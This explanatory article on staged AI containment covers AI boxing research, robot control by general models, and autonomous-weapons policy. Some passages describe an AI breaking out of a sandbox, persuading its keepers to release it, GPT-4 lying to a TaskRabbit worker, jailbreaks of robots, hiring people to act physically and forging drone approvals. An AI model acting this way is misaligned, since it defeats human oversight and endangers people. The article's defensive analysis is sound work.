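# Staged containment of an emerging AI: withholding machine bodies, weapons and network access

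## What the proposal says and what it assumes

Staged containment is a proposal for keeping an artificial intelligence (AI) harmless while people find out what it can do. The AI's developers withhold its means of acting on the world, such as robot bodies, weapon controls and connections to critical systems, and relax those limits one step at a time as evidence of safety accumulates. A critical system is one whose misuse could cause mass harm, such as a power grid or the network a state's leaders use to order the use of nuclear weapons. Researchers have worked on the technical side of the idea under the names AI containment, AI confinement and AI boxing. Outside research, people usually treat it as common sense that a machine that might be dangerous should not be connected to anything dangerous.

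Suppose a laboratory has just trained a new AI model. It answers questions better than any of the laboratory's earlier models, and nobody yet knows the full range of its abilities. The chemists want the model to run a robot arm at their bench, the product team wants to connect it to the internet, and a defence ministry offers a contract to use it in military planning. The staff can accept, refuse or postpone each request. The defence contract is the most realistic of the three. Klare (2026) reported in The Nation that in July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for advanced AI models.

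### The argument

The case for "not yet" has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An AI's abilities grow gradually, so that people can observe each level and respond before the next.
2. Serious harm needs a channel, meaning any route by which an AI's output can change something outside it: a motor, a network link, or a person who reads its answers.
3. People decide which channels exist.

Therefore people can keep the channels closed until the AI has earned trust, and then open them one at a time.

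Premises 2 and 3 together justify leaving the arm unplugged indefinitely. If harm needs a channel and the staff control the channels, a model without dangerous channels cannot do serious harm, whatever its abilities or aims. If premise 1 also holds, the staff could later decide to plug the arm in, because they have time to watch the model at one level of ability and use what they see to decide about the next.

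In this scheme, a stage is a period in which the AI has a fixed set of channels, and it ends with a decision to widen or narrow them. During an early stage, the laboratory might run the model on an air-gapped computer, which has no network connection to any other system, and let a few staff members read its answers. Some months later, the model might drive the arm slowly, on harmless materials, with a chemist beside the off switch. The military contract could wait much longer. "Trust" here means accumulated evidence of safety, not how agreeable the model is to talk to.

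The scheme treats ability and access separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, expresses this as high capability ≠ high autonomy. A system can analyse a problem and recommend an action without the authority to carry it out. The paper recommends basing this authority on the application and its safeguards, and not increasing it automatically as performance improves. So if the laboratory's model suddenly becomes much better at chemistry, that alone is not a reason to give it control of the arm.

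### Models, agents and channels

The laboratory has built an AI model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines a model as a computer program, often one created by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). On its own, the laboratory's model only takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into an AI system by adding components such as a user interface or a content filter.

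An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a robot. The *Singapore Consensus* adds that an agent makes plans, adapts to uncertain outcomes, and works with little or no human oversight. Bengio and colleagues write that agents differ from earlier generative AI because they can act, directly changing their surroundings and any system they are connected to. Turning a model into an agent is therefore largely a matter of giving it channels through which to act. For example, a chatbot can become an agent without further training if someone writes code that passes its output to a command line.

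The three requests would open three different channels. The robot arm is an actuator, a device that turns a signal into physical action; a valve and a weapon release are actuators too. The internet link would connect the model to many other machines and to people, though it moves nothing itself. The contract's channel is harder to see. Even if the ministry never connected the model to a weapon, its officers would still read the model's assessments before making their decisions. The model would then have indirect influence, which means affecting a decision by shaping the information people use to make it, without any authority to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* holds that limits on access must cover such indirect channels, since a person or another program can act on what the model produces even if the model itself cannot operate anything.

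Here, "channel" includes human readers as well as motors and cables. If only motors and cables counted, premise 2 would be a bold factual claim. Including human readers makes premise 2 much easier to accept, but premise 3 then has to cover more, because the staff must control who reads the model's output and what those readers do with it.

Software researchers have a strict version of premise 2. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a way to produce a machine-checked proof that the software layer between an AI agent and everything else never lets through an action that breaks the policy. The proof holds for any sequence of actions the AI might produce. It depends on the assumption that every externally visible effect available to the agent passes through that layer, which the paper calls effect exclusivity. For the laboratory, this would mean that the model can move the arm only through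 the program that checks its commands.

### Limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it wants

The staff could also try to train the model not to misuse the arm even if it had full control of it. This is alignment, the effort to make an AI's behaviour, goals and values match what people intend. Containment limits the model's reach without changing its aims. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), writing as head of Microsoft AI, describes containment as a way to "secure and control" an AI, and alignment as making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. In a January 2026 post, quoted in Business Chief's *Inside CEO Mustafa Suleyman's Vision for Microsoft AI*, he argued that containment has to come first because alignment without it is "the equivalent of asking nicely".

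*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-based from intrinsic claims in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Control-based claims rest on limits outside the model. An "actuation-limited" system cannot issue direct commands to industrial equipment, as when a laboratory leaves a robot arm unplugged. An "access-limited" system cannot reach networks or data without permission, and a "tool-use limited" system can run only approved tools. Intrinsic claims rest on the model itself, for example on training that leads it to refuse dangerous requests. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a refusal from a filter around the model counts as control-based but looks the same to the user.

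The two kinds of claim also call for different evidence. Lee and colleagues note that if a system has no external network access, one can deduce that it cannot send sensitive data out. A claim that the model will refuse requires testing its behaviour and then generalising to untested cases. A large part of containment's appeal is that an engineer can check a system's network connections without understanding how the model works.

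Some practitioners go further and place no trust in the model at all. They rely on the architecture around it, for example on isolation and data masking, which *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) calls containment-based trust. One practitioner in the paper takes a zero-trust stance toward the model because his AI systems process the personal data of millions of citizens. Staged containment also starts with no trust in the model, but it assumes that the model's record will eventually justify wider access.

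### The everyday form

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, has put the proposal most plainly: "don't give computers the capability to launch devastating weapons". It was responding to alarm over a March 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department. According to WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI*, that report warned that AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species".

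EFF observes that the frightening scenarios, from films like *WarGames* to simulations in which an AI supposedly favours nuclear strikes, all end with a computer that either has the power to fire or convinces people to fire by simulating an imminent attack. EFF wants to close both the direct and the indirect channel. It would deny algorithms the final decision and build safeguards so that generative AI cannot impersonate or simulate an order to launch.

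This version depends almost entirely on premise 3. EFF argues that people train these systems and give them control of weapons, and says, "We could just not." Premise 1 hardly matters to this version, because EFF does not believe that a mind is emerging. It regards AI as an algorithmic system that picks likely outcomes from the data people fed it, and the danger it describes is error. A model taught that nations nearly always retaliate when missiles come at them will retaliate the first time it mistakes a flock of birds for missiles. EFF rejects giving a computer launch authority and describes no later stage at which it would receive it, whereas staged containment in general only delays access.

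### The research form

Academic work on containment starts from a very different picture, in which the machine may be cleverer than its keepers and pursue goals they did not intend. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) ask how researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that performs about as well as people at most cognitive tasks. They define containment as preventing the AGI from tampering with its environment without authorisation and preserving the integrity of what researchers observe during tests. The second requirement matters a great deal to staged containment, which bases trust on observation. If the laboratory's model could edit its own logs, it could be given the robot arm on the basis of a false record.

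The main example is a hypothetical AGI with no malice, whose only objective is a high score at Super Mario Brothers. It explores the game thoroughly and finds bugs, as human players have. Some of these bugs let a player run arbitrary code and set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in the score field. But the software that reports the score to the AGI may store it in a format that allows larger numbers. So the AGI looks for another flaw, breaks out of the simulated console and runs code on the host server. From there it might discover the internet and other games of Mario with low scores.

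Tests are how researchers would learn about such tendencies, but the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. Hence the need for a container, which Babcock and colleagues describe as an extension or modification of the software on which the AGI runs. It should meet six requirements:

- It blocks unintended inputs and outputs. The internet is the obvious one, but an AGI might also signal through radio interference or read deleted files on a disk.
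- It protects log files and debugging information, so that a programmer sees the computation that really took place.
- It supports reliable checks, including tripwires that shut the AGI down if something looks wrong and that the AGI can neither remove nor study in detail.
- It makes runs reproducible: the same inputs give the same result.
- It allows a secure reset of the hardware after each test.
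- It isolates tests from one another, so that experiments on the same hardware cannot exchange information.

An air gap reduces the number of channels but does not protect the test data or the hardware.

The 2016 paper sorts containment mechanisms into light, medium and heavy according to how much they burden the developers. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) keeps the three names and gives examples.

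| Category | Burden on developers | Examples | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like using a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes | Teams that do not have an AGI but might create one before they notice |
| Medium | Noticeable loss of performance or convenience | Stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs; real-time outside supervision with regular drills | Teams that know they may have a human-level AI |
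| Heavy | Severe loss of performance or usefulness | Only a few yes/no answers, in shuffled order; running the AI under encryption; a data centre in a very inaccessible place | A superintelligent AI |

In 2017 the standard for "heavy" also became stricter: developers need strong theoretical reason to believe that the AI cannot get around it.

Staged containment loosens the limits as evidence accumulates, whereas Babcock and colleagues' categories tighten them as the AI becomes more intelligent. The two approaches are compatible if the laboratory tracks both the evidence and the AI's intelligence. A model with a spotless record might need fewer channels for a while if it has just become far more capable, which is why a stage can end with tighter limits.

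The research form also relies less on gradual growth. The 2017 paper distinguishes a soft takeoff, in which abilities increase slowly enough for people to study them by experiment, from a hard takeoff, in which they rise sharply after some critical point, perhaps because the AI improves its own design. Premise 1 in effect assumes a soft takeoff. A container, by contrast, should stay secure even if the AGI is significantly more intelligent than its developers expected.

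The proposal's designers agree with sceptics that containment is "not a long-term solution". They cite the writer Vernor Vinge, who called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. Critical vulnerabilities had emerged within the previous two years in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they examined, and they saw no reason to think any such product would ever withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence. Competition also limits containment in practice, because a team that took on the burden of heavy containment would fall behind its rivals.

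They treat containment as a tool for testing and argue that lasting protection has to come from the AI's aims. They name two properties to develop inside the container. Value learning means that the AI learns what humans value and furthers it. Corrigibility means that it helps its creators find and fix its flaws, or at least does not resist. An AGI with both would need no container, but developers are unlikely to get them right on the first try. Containment and value learning also conflict to some extent, because an AI needs information about people's preferences to learn their values, and the same information would help it manipulate them.

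The milder forms of containment are now ordinary engineering. The 2016 paper linked containment to least privilege, the security principle of giving a program only the permissions it needs, and Bengio and colleagues now list least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents. OpenAI, for example, runs its Codex coding agents with network access off by default and lets them edit files only in the active workspace. Least privilege grants access according to the needs of the current task, while staged containment also requires the AI to have earned that access through its past behavior.

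### Which premise each safeguard depends on

Withholding machine bodies depends on premise 2, because it protects people only if an AI without a body lacks the means to do serious physical harm. Withholding weapons tests premise 3, because the governments and armed forces that control that channel have their own reasons to open it. Keeping AI out of nuclear command also depends on premise 2, which is harder to satisfy here because an AI with no authority to launch may still influence the warnings and assessments that leaders act on. Cutting network connections relies on premise 3 in its most literal sense, that operators know and control every link their machines have.

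Premises 2 and 3 may both fail because of the people who read an isolated AI's answers. These readers are a channel to the outside world and also decide whether to open the other channels, so a persuasive enough AI might convince them to let it out. Granting access in stages works only if growth is gradual, as premise 1 assumes, and if people can tell when an AI has earned trust. Premise 3 is also in question when a rival laboratory, or anyone else with a copy of a comparable model, connects it to the kind of robot arm that the first laboratory withheld.

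## Withholding machine bodies

In 1948 Alan Turing considered giving a thinking machine a body and decided against it. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he wrote that one way to build such a machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery, including cameras, microphones, wheels and mechanical hands. He thought the machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and that "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". He proposed working instead on a brain "more or less without a body", with at most organs of sight, speech and hearing.

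Turing's early argument against giving a thinking machine a body was mostly practical, and only half a sentence of it concerned safety. He also objected that the machine would be enormous if engineers built it with the techniques of the day, and that it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. He thought building a whole artificial man was probably the "sure" way to get a thinking machine, but he dropped the idea because it seemed "altogether too slow and impracticable". Practical obstacles tend to go away, so anyone who wants to keep AI out of bodies today has to base the case on safety.

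### How a general model controls a robot

Turing mentioned in passing that the brain could stay in one place and control the body from a distance. General-purpose AI models now run robots this way, usually from a data centre. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces this development. In 2022 Google's SayCan system used a language model only to plan. The model broke a job like cleaning up a spill into steps such as finding a rag, and separate software moved the robot. A year later Google researchers trained a language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to turn a camera image and an instruction into positions for the robot's gripper. Engineers call the result a vision-language-action model. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model that turned out to be able to choose the gripper positions itself.

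*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested Astra on a two-armed robot, mostly in simulation, with no other trained software between the model and the motors. The first two columns below follow this set-up. The last column lists what a developer could withhold at each step.

| Step | What happens | What a developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Task | People give the model a goal, some advice and a list of commands | The command that moves the robot |
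| Observation | Three cameras and the joint sensors report the scene and the position of the arms | Camera views and other aids to perception |
| Decision | The model outputs a target position for one or both hands, or gives up | Trained controllers that turn a loose instruction into skilled movement |
| Conversion | Ordinary software rejects invalid targets and works out how each joint must turn | Speed, force, reach and entry to certain areas |
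| Movement | The motors run, the sensors report where the hands ended up, and the loop starts again | Power, or any movement that a person has not approved |

Local safety limits belong in the conversion step. They are weak in this system, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the conversion does not guarantee safe or collision-free movement. The software can calculate whether the arm can reach a point, but it cannot determine whether the point is a cup or somebody's hand. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues suggest stricter limits for some uses, such as a weaker grip for robots that lift elderly people.

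The observation and decision steps matter more than they seem to. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, gave twelve models control of several robot bodies. The best model completed only 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks when it controlled a simulated arm directly. The researchers then added a small red marker that the model could move around the camera image to find out what object was at that point and how far away it was. On a ten-task subset, the same model's success rate rose from 6% to 32%. Legged robots showed a similar gap. No model could get a humanoid off the floor, but models could steer a robot dog through simple courses once they had a trained walking controller, which is widely available for most commercial robot dogs. A laboratory that tests a model without such tools will underestimate it, so adding a tool should count as opening a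 channel, even if the robot stays the same.

The laboratory in the earlier example controls every row of the table because it owns both the model and the arm. A company that sells access to its model controls much less. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the people running the robot wrote the movement command themselves, and the model used it like any other software tool. Williams describes an OpenAI employee who gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. A customer could build the same kind of set-up at home. The company could forbid this in its terms of use, monitor for it or train the model to refuse, but the only thing it could shut off is the customer's account.

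### Robots in late 2026

Humanoid robot bodies are becoming plentiful. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that the market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter. There is no exact figure. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one count of 19,100, Counterpoint's count of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese firms alone shipped over 30,000. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) covers the same half-year and attributes more than 97% of shipments to Chinese manufacturers. The largest of them, AgiBot, told reporters it had built 20,000 robots in total by September, according to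 Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). All these figures include robots regardless of the software that runs them.

General models have also abruptly become much better at using machine bodies. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra on 42 simulated tasks, 50 times each. It succeeded in 22.48% of trials, more than any of the 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% with the same commands and conversion software. A committee that had tested GPT-5.5 and concluded that robot access hardly mattered would have been wrong one model later. This casts doubt on premise 1, the assumption that abilities grow slowly enough for people to respond at each level.

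Tests on physical robots also show rapid improvement. The robotics company XDOF runs 16 tasks on real two-armed machines, 30 times each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位, reports that Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. General language models also hold the top two places in an index from the robot-testing company Playground, which compares robot-control systems across benchmarks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best system's relative score rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but if each new stage of robot access required a year-long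 trial, the test results would be out of date long before the trial ended.

Language models' ability to control robots is still very uneven. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports on models that controlled a simulated humanoid in household and factory tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and added numbers on an abacus without failing, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Zhang and colleagues found the same split. Astra arranged number blocks into the largest possible number in 60% of trials, compared with 4.7% for the best specialised model, but built a block tower in only 2%, compared with 78.7%.

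Astra is also slow. It took 18.56 seconds per decision in one test, and in another it spent four hours and $55 putting a pen in a pen holder. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 数智前线, collects these results and compares them with a BMW production line that loads a part every 37 seconds. This slowness is an unintended safeguard because it gives a bystander time to reach the stop button, but that time will shrink as models get faster.

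Researchers publish far fewer figures on safety than on success, and most known failures are anecdotes. Unsafe actions damaged equipment during Zhang and colleagues' hardware tests. In Berman and colleagues' office, a Claude model steering a real robot dog judged that a small bin was off to the left, walked the dog straight into it, and dragged it for a couple of metres before people stopped the dog. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was supposed to find a table but sent the dog charging at the table's reflection in a glass door, and someone stopped it in time.

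Researchers have measured deliberate misuse better than these errors of perception. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey and colleagues, 2024) used adversarial prompts to make a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a simulated self-driving system accept harmful instructions, often with a success rate of 100%. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks, lists detonating explosives and deliberately colliding with people among the tasks that such attacks could make robots perform. The models behind the 2024 results are old now, and newer ones may resist better, but a robot that runs on a language model can inherit the model's weaknesses.

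### What a body adds, and what an AI can do without one

A body lets an AI use physical force directly. Perlo and colleagues point out that an embodied system can hit, cut or bump people, intentionally or not, and that it can cause immediate physical damage more easily than software can. A body also gives an AI access to places. A robot that cleans an office at night is in the room with the filing cabinets and the servers. If it has good hands, it could undo other parts of the containment, for example by plugging a network cable into a computer that its owners had deliberately left disconnected. An AI that can fetch, carry and repair things also does not need people to agree to do those jobs for it.

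An AI without a body can still get a surprising amount of physical work done by paying for it, so withholding machine bodies may not be enough to prevent serious harm.

The best-known example is a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), in which the Alignment Research Center, a research group, had GPT-4 try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. With some help from the researchers, GPT-4 contacted a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit, who solved it. The errand was an ordinary paid job, though GPT-4 lied about being human. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, and asked people at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, to restock the fridge for an hourly fee. It ran the shop at a loss. At one point it told customers that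 it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It could not do so, because physical work in the shop always needed a person.

Laboratories and factories also take orders online, and an AI without a body could place them if it had an account, a delivery address and a means of payment. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built around GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and ran them on laboratory robots. The system also wrote working instructions for a commercial "cloud lab", where customers order experiments over the internet. Other companies will machine a metal part from an uploaded drawing, print a circuit board or post custom DNA.

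An AI without a body can still cause physical harm, because it can hire people to apply force, enter buildings and plug in cables. But every physical step has to go through a person, a company or a machine that somebody else controls. This dependence provides important safeguards that a humanoid robot under the AI's control would not. A locksmith can refuse a strange job or ring the police, many DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences, and payments leave records.

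Human helpers are least likely to object when each sees only a harmless part of the task. Someone paid to collect a parcel and leave it at a door has no reason to be suspicious. Objections also become less likely as suppliers automate, because an order can go from a web form to a robot arm without anyone seeing it. A laboratory that wants to keep its model from acting physically should withhold bank cards and supplier accounts as carefully as it withholds a robot arm, and probably sooner, because a model with a card could pay many people to act for it.

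### Stopping a robot and undoing what it did

Staged containment assumes that people can go back a stage when something goes wrong. With software, engineers can often do this easily by stopping the program and restoring a saved copy. Babcock and colleagues' requirements for a container included a secure reset after each test. A reset can't repair a broken dish or heal an injured person. Physical tests are also harder to repeat exactly, so the evidence for widening access is noisier and takes longer to gather. XDOF needs six identical workstations and 30 runs per task to average out differences between machines and random disturbances.

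Switching a robot off safely can be hard. An arm bolted to a bench usually stops when someone cuts the power, but a drone falls out of the sky, and a two-legged robot that is balancing falls over, perhaps onto someone. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, advised people to stay at least three metres away from full-size walking robots. Vermeer and colleagues propose that a malfunctioning robot should give first priority to avoiding people, then to avoiding critical infrastructure, and then to moving to a safe place and waiting for repair. This is sensible, but it requires some of the robot's software to keep working properly while the robot shuts down. If an intruder or a misbehaving AI controls that software too, the robot can no longer be relied on to shut down safely.

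For now, cutting the connection is another way to stop a robot controlled by a general model. Astra is much too large to run on board, as Williams notes, so it can't control the robot without the link. This limitation gives engineers a reason to install a small local model that takes over when the internet drops out. Once they do, cutting the connection no longer guarantees that the robot stops.

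A single robot in a locked room is easier to stop than a program that has spread to other computers, because the robot is in one place, cannot copy itself and has a battery that runs down. Embodiment can make AI harder to shut off when many robots are involved. Vermeer and colleagues worry that an attacker could exploit a flaw common to many robots at once. In one of their scenarios, hijacked robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads against the emergency services. About a million people live or work in the area. Someone would have to stop thousands of machines at the same moment, and the machines might no longer respond to their owners' commands.

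### Should anyone ban the combination?

The case for keeping AI out of robot bodies starts from that scenario. If a single software update could put millions of capable machines under the control of an attacker, or of an AI with aims of its own, the safest course is never to build machines that contain a general AI or that one could reach. A ban would also spare regulators from having to judge each model's trustworthiness, which nobody does reliably yet. One of Vermeer and colleagues' sample policies is a version of this ban. It would prohibit artificial general intelligence in the systems that control mobile robots, vehicles and drones, and let narrow, specialised AI control them instead. A companion policy would stop a general AI from writing or downloading robot controllers without direct human authorisation and supervision.

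The RAND researchers offer these as examples. Their central finding is that there are few if any comprehensive "no regrets" options, meaning rules that limit risky combinations of abilities without hurting innovation and economic competitiveness. Mobility, skilled hands and a capable onboard computer make a robot dangerous for the same reasons that they make it useful. Governments would have to agree that a ban's benefits outweighed its harms, inspectors would have to check enormous numbers of machines, and manufacturers could design robots that fell just outside the ban's wording.

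Astra is a general model that can control a robot by sending coordinates to ordinary software, which contains no AI and only does geometry. A ban on general AI "in" robot controllers might not cover Astra, because the model runs in a data centre. A wider ban on any general model sending commands to any motor would cover it, but would also cover a chatbot that turns down the heating.

Vermeer and colleagues also suggest restricting robots' wireless reception to authorised sources, which would make remote hijacking harder. But a robot that cannot call on a distant model needs its intelligence on board, and they most fear a mobile robot with skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run a general AI. Preventing a robot from either running a general AI on board or reaching one remotely leaves a fairly simple machine built for one job, which is roughly what they recommend for most purposes.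 Each robot would have only the hardware and software its task requires, and anyone who wanted more would have to justify it. They would ban a few things outright, including weaponised general-purpose robots in civilian hands and all robots in places like military command centres.

This is staged containment for hardware, and it seems more workable than a total ban because an inspector can check whether a robot has hands, how fast it moves and how much computing it carries. Berman and colleagues want similar limits in software, so that a model with physical access can affect certain objects but not others. The laboratory could start with an arm that has a slow, weak gripper and sits inside a closed cabinet, before giving the model any machine on wheels.

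The trouble is that humanoid robots are sold on their ability to do many different tasks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a roboticist called reliability and safety the biggest remaining bottleneck. He thought the industry generally planned to make robots so valuable that society would create a new safety class for them and tolerate the danger, as it does with cars.

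## Withholding control of weapons

Weapons are actuators designed to do harm, and even the RAND researchers who found so few acceptable limits on ordinary robots were ready to ban weaponised general-purpose robots in civilian hands. But armed forces own most of the weapons that matter, and they have been automating them for decades. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that in the early 1990s could find, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself. Anyone who wants to keep AI away from weapons therefore has to decide which of a weapon's functions AI should not control.

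### From detection to release

Military writers call the sequence from first sighting to strike the kill chain. They divide it in different ways, but the table uses five links, with a drone hunting for tanks as the example. The last column shows what a ban on AI weapon control would mean at each link. Staged containment implies such a ban, but no country has adopted it in this form.

| Link | What happens | What AI already does | Under a ban |
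|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A camera or radar picks up an object | Scans images and signals | AI may do this |
| Identify | The object turns out to be a tank and not a tractor | Recognises and tracks objects | AI may do this |
| Select | This tank becomes the target, ahead of others | Ranks targets and proposes strikes; a few weapons reportedly choose alone | AI may suggest, but a person chooses |
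| Approve | Someone with authority allows the attack | Nothing in most weapons; a fully autonomous weapon skips this link | Only a person may do this |
| Release | The drone dives and its warhead explodes | Steers the final approach and times the explosion | AI may carry out the approved attack |

Contractors already sell command systems that assign tasks to drones automatically and propose kill chains to soldiers, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). A ban on AI control of weapons would allow these systems as long as a person makes the choice, though that person may know only what the system shows them.

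The ban would also allow a good deal of autonomy after approval. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used small drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then correct their course after losing the radio signal, prioritise targets by onboard computer vision, and explode on impact. Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, would break the ban. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator.

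Delays between approval and release create the hard cases. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that a scout had seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is doubtful whether anybody selected those targets. A workable ban would need to limit how long an approval lasts and how large an area it covers.

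### No interface, or only a missing permission

There are two ways to keep an AI from firing a weapon. The first is to give it no interface to the weapon. If a crew loads and fires a howitzer by hand, an AI can't fire it until somebody builds a mechanism that does the crew's job. The second is to connect the AI to the weapon but have the software wait for a person's approval.

Many modern drones are of the second kind. The American company Anduril makes the Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission by themselves, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon, but that the manufacturer's design and the users' operating procedures make it semi-autonomous.

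Removing human authorisation of this kind is much easier than adding a missing interface. Fitting motors to thousands of howitzers would take months and people would notice, whereas changing a rule in a drone's software might take an afternoon. An intruder, or an AI that had gained access to the drone's controls, might also be able to forge the operator's approval.

Outsiders can't easily check the second kind either. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. No comparable instrument can show whether a drone's software will wait for permission.

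Engineers could build the approval step into hardware, for example with an arming circuit that closes only when an operator turns a key. This is probably the best compromise for a weapon whose crew is nearby. It works badly for a drone 50 kilometres away, because the key's signal has to travel over a radio link that the enemy is trying to jam.

### The American rule

The best-known national policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the version then in force neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", though people often take the directive for a ban.

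The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps that approach. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise possible targets and decide when to fire, but it may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The distinction therefore depends on who performs the "select" step of the chain.

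Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler, a congressional analyst cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), says this does not require manual control, so a person could assess the area, decide to deploy the weapon, and then let it operate autonomously.

Most autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval by three senior officials, one before formal development and one before use in the field. At the second, the officials must verify, among other things, that:

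- tests under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, have assessed the weapon's reliability;
- operators can understand the system's status and switch its functions on and off;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures.

If the algorithms, mission or types of target later change substantially, the approval lapses and the review starts again. This is fairly close to staged containment, in that access depends on evidence, comes in steps and is reset by a big change in the system.

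The exceptions weaken the rule. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for any other weapon in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, which a general AI model could use without new hardware. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it also does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown armed drones for years.

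Since the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress has required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, including its reason and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to send another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

The same act ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and artificial general intelligence. A report to Congress, due by 31 January 2027, must cover, among other things, guardrails that keep appropriate decisions with people. The committee is the closest the American system comes to planning for an emerging AI, but it has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. At the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that it had been set up.

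### What the president and Congress want to change

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, which ended in early September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update is supposed to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, in line with the memorandum's general policy of faster military use. The memorandum does not specify what should happen to the human judgment standard, the senior reviews or the waiver.

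No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline, which leaves the 2023 text as the only public guide. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so part of the policy may stay secret.

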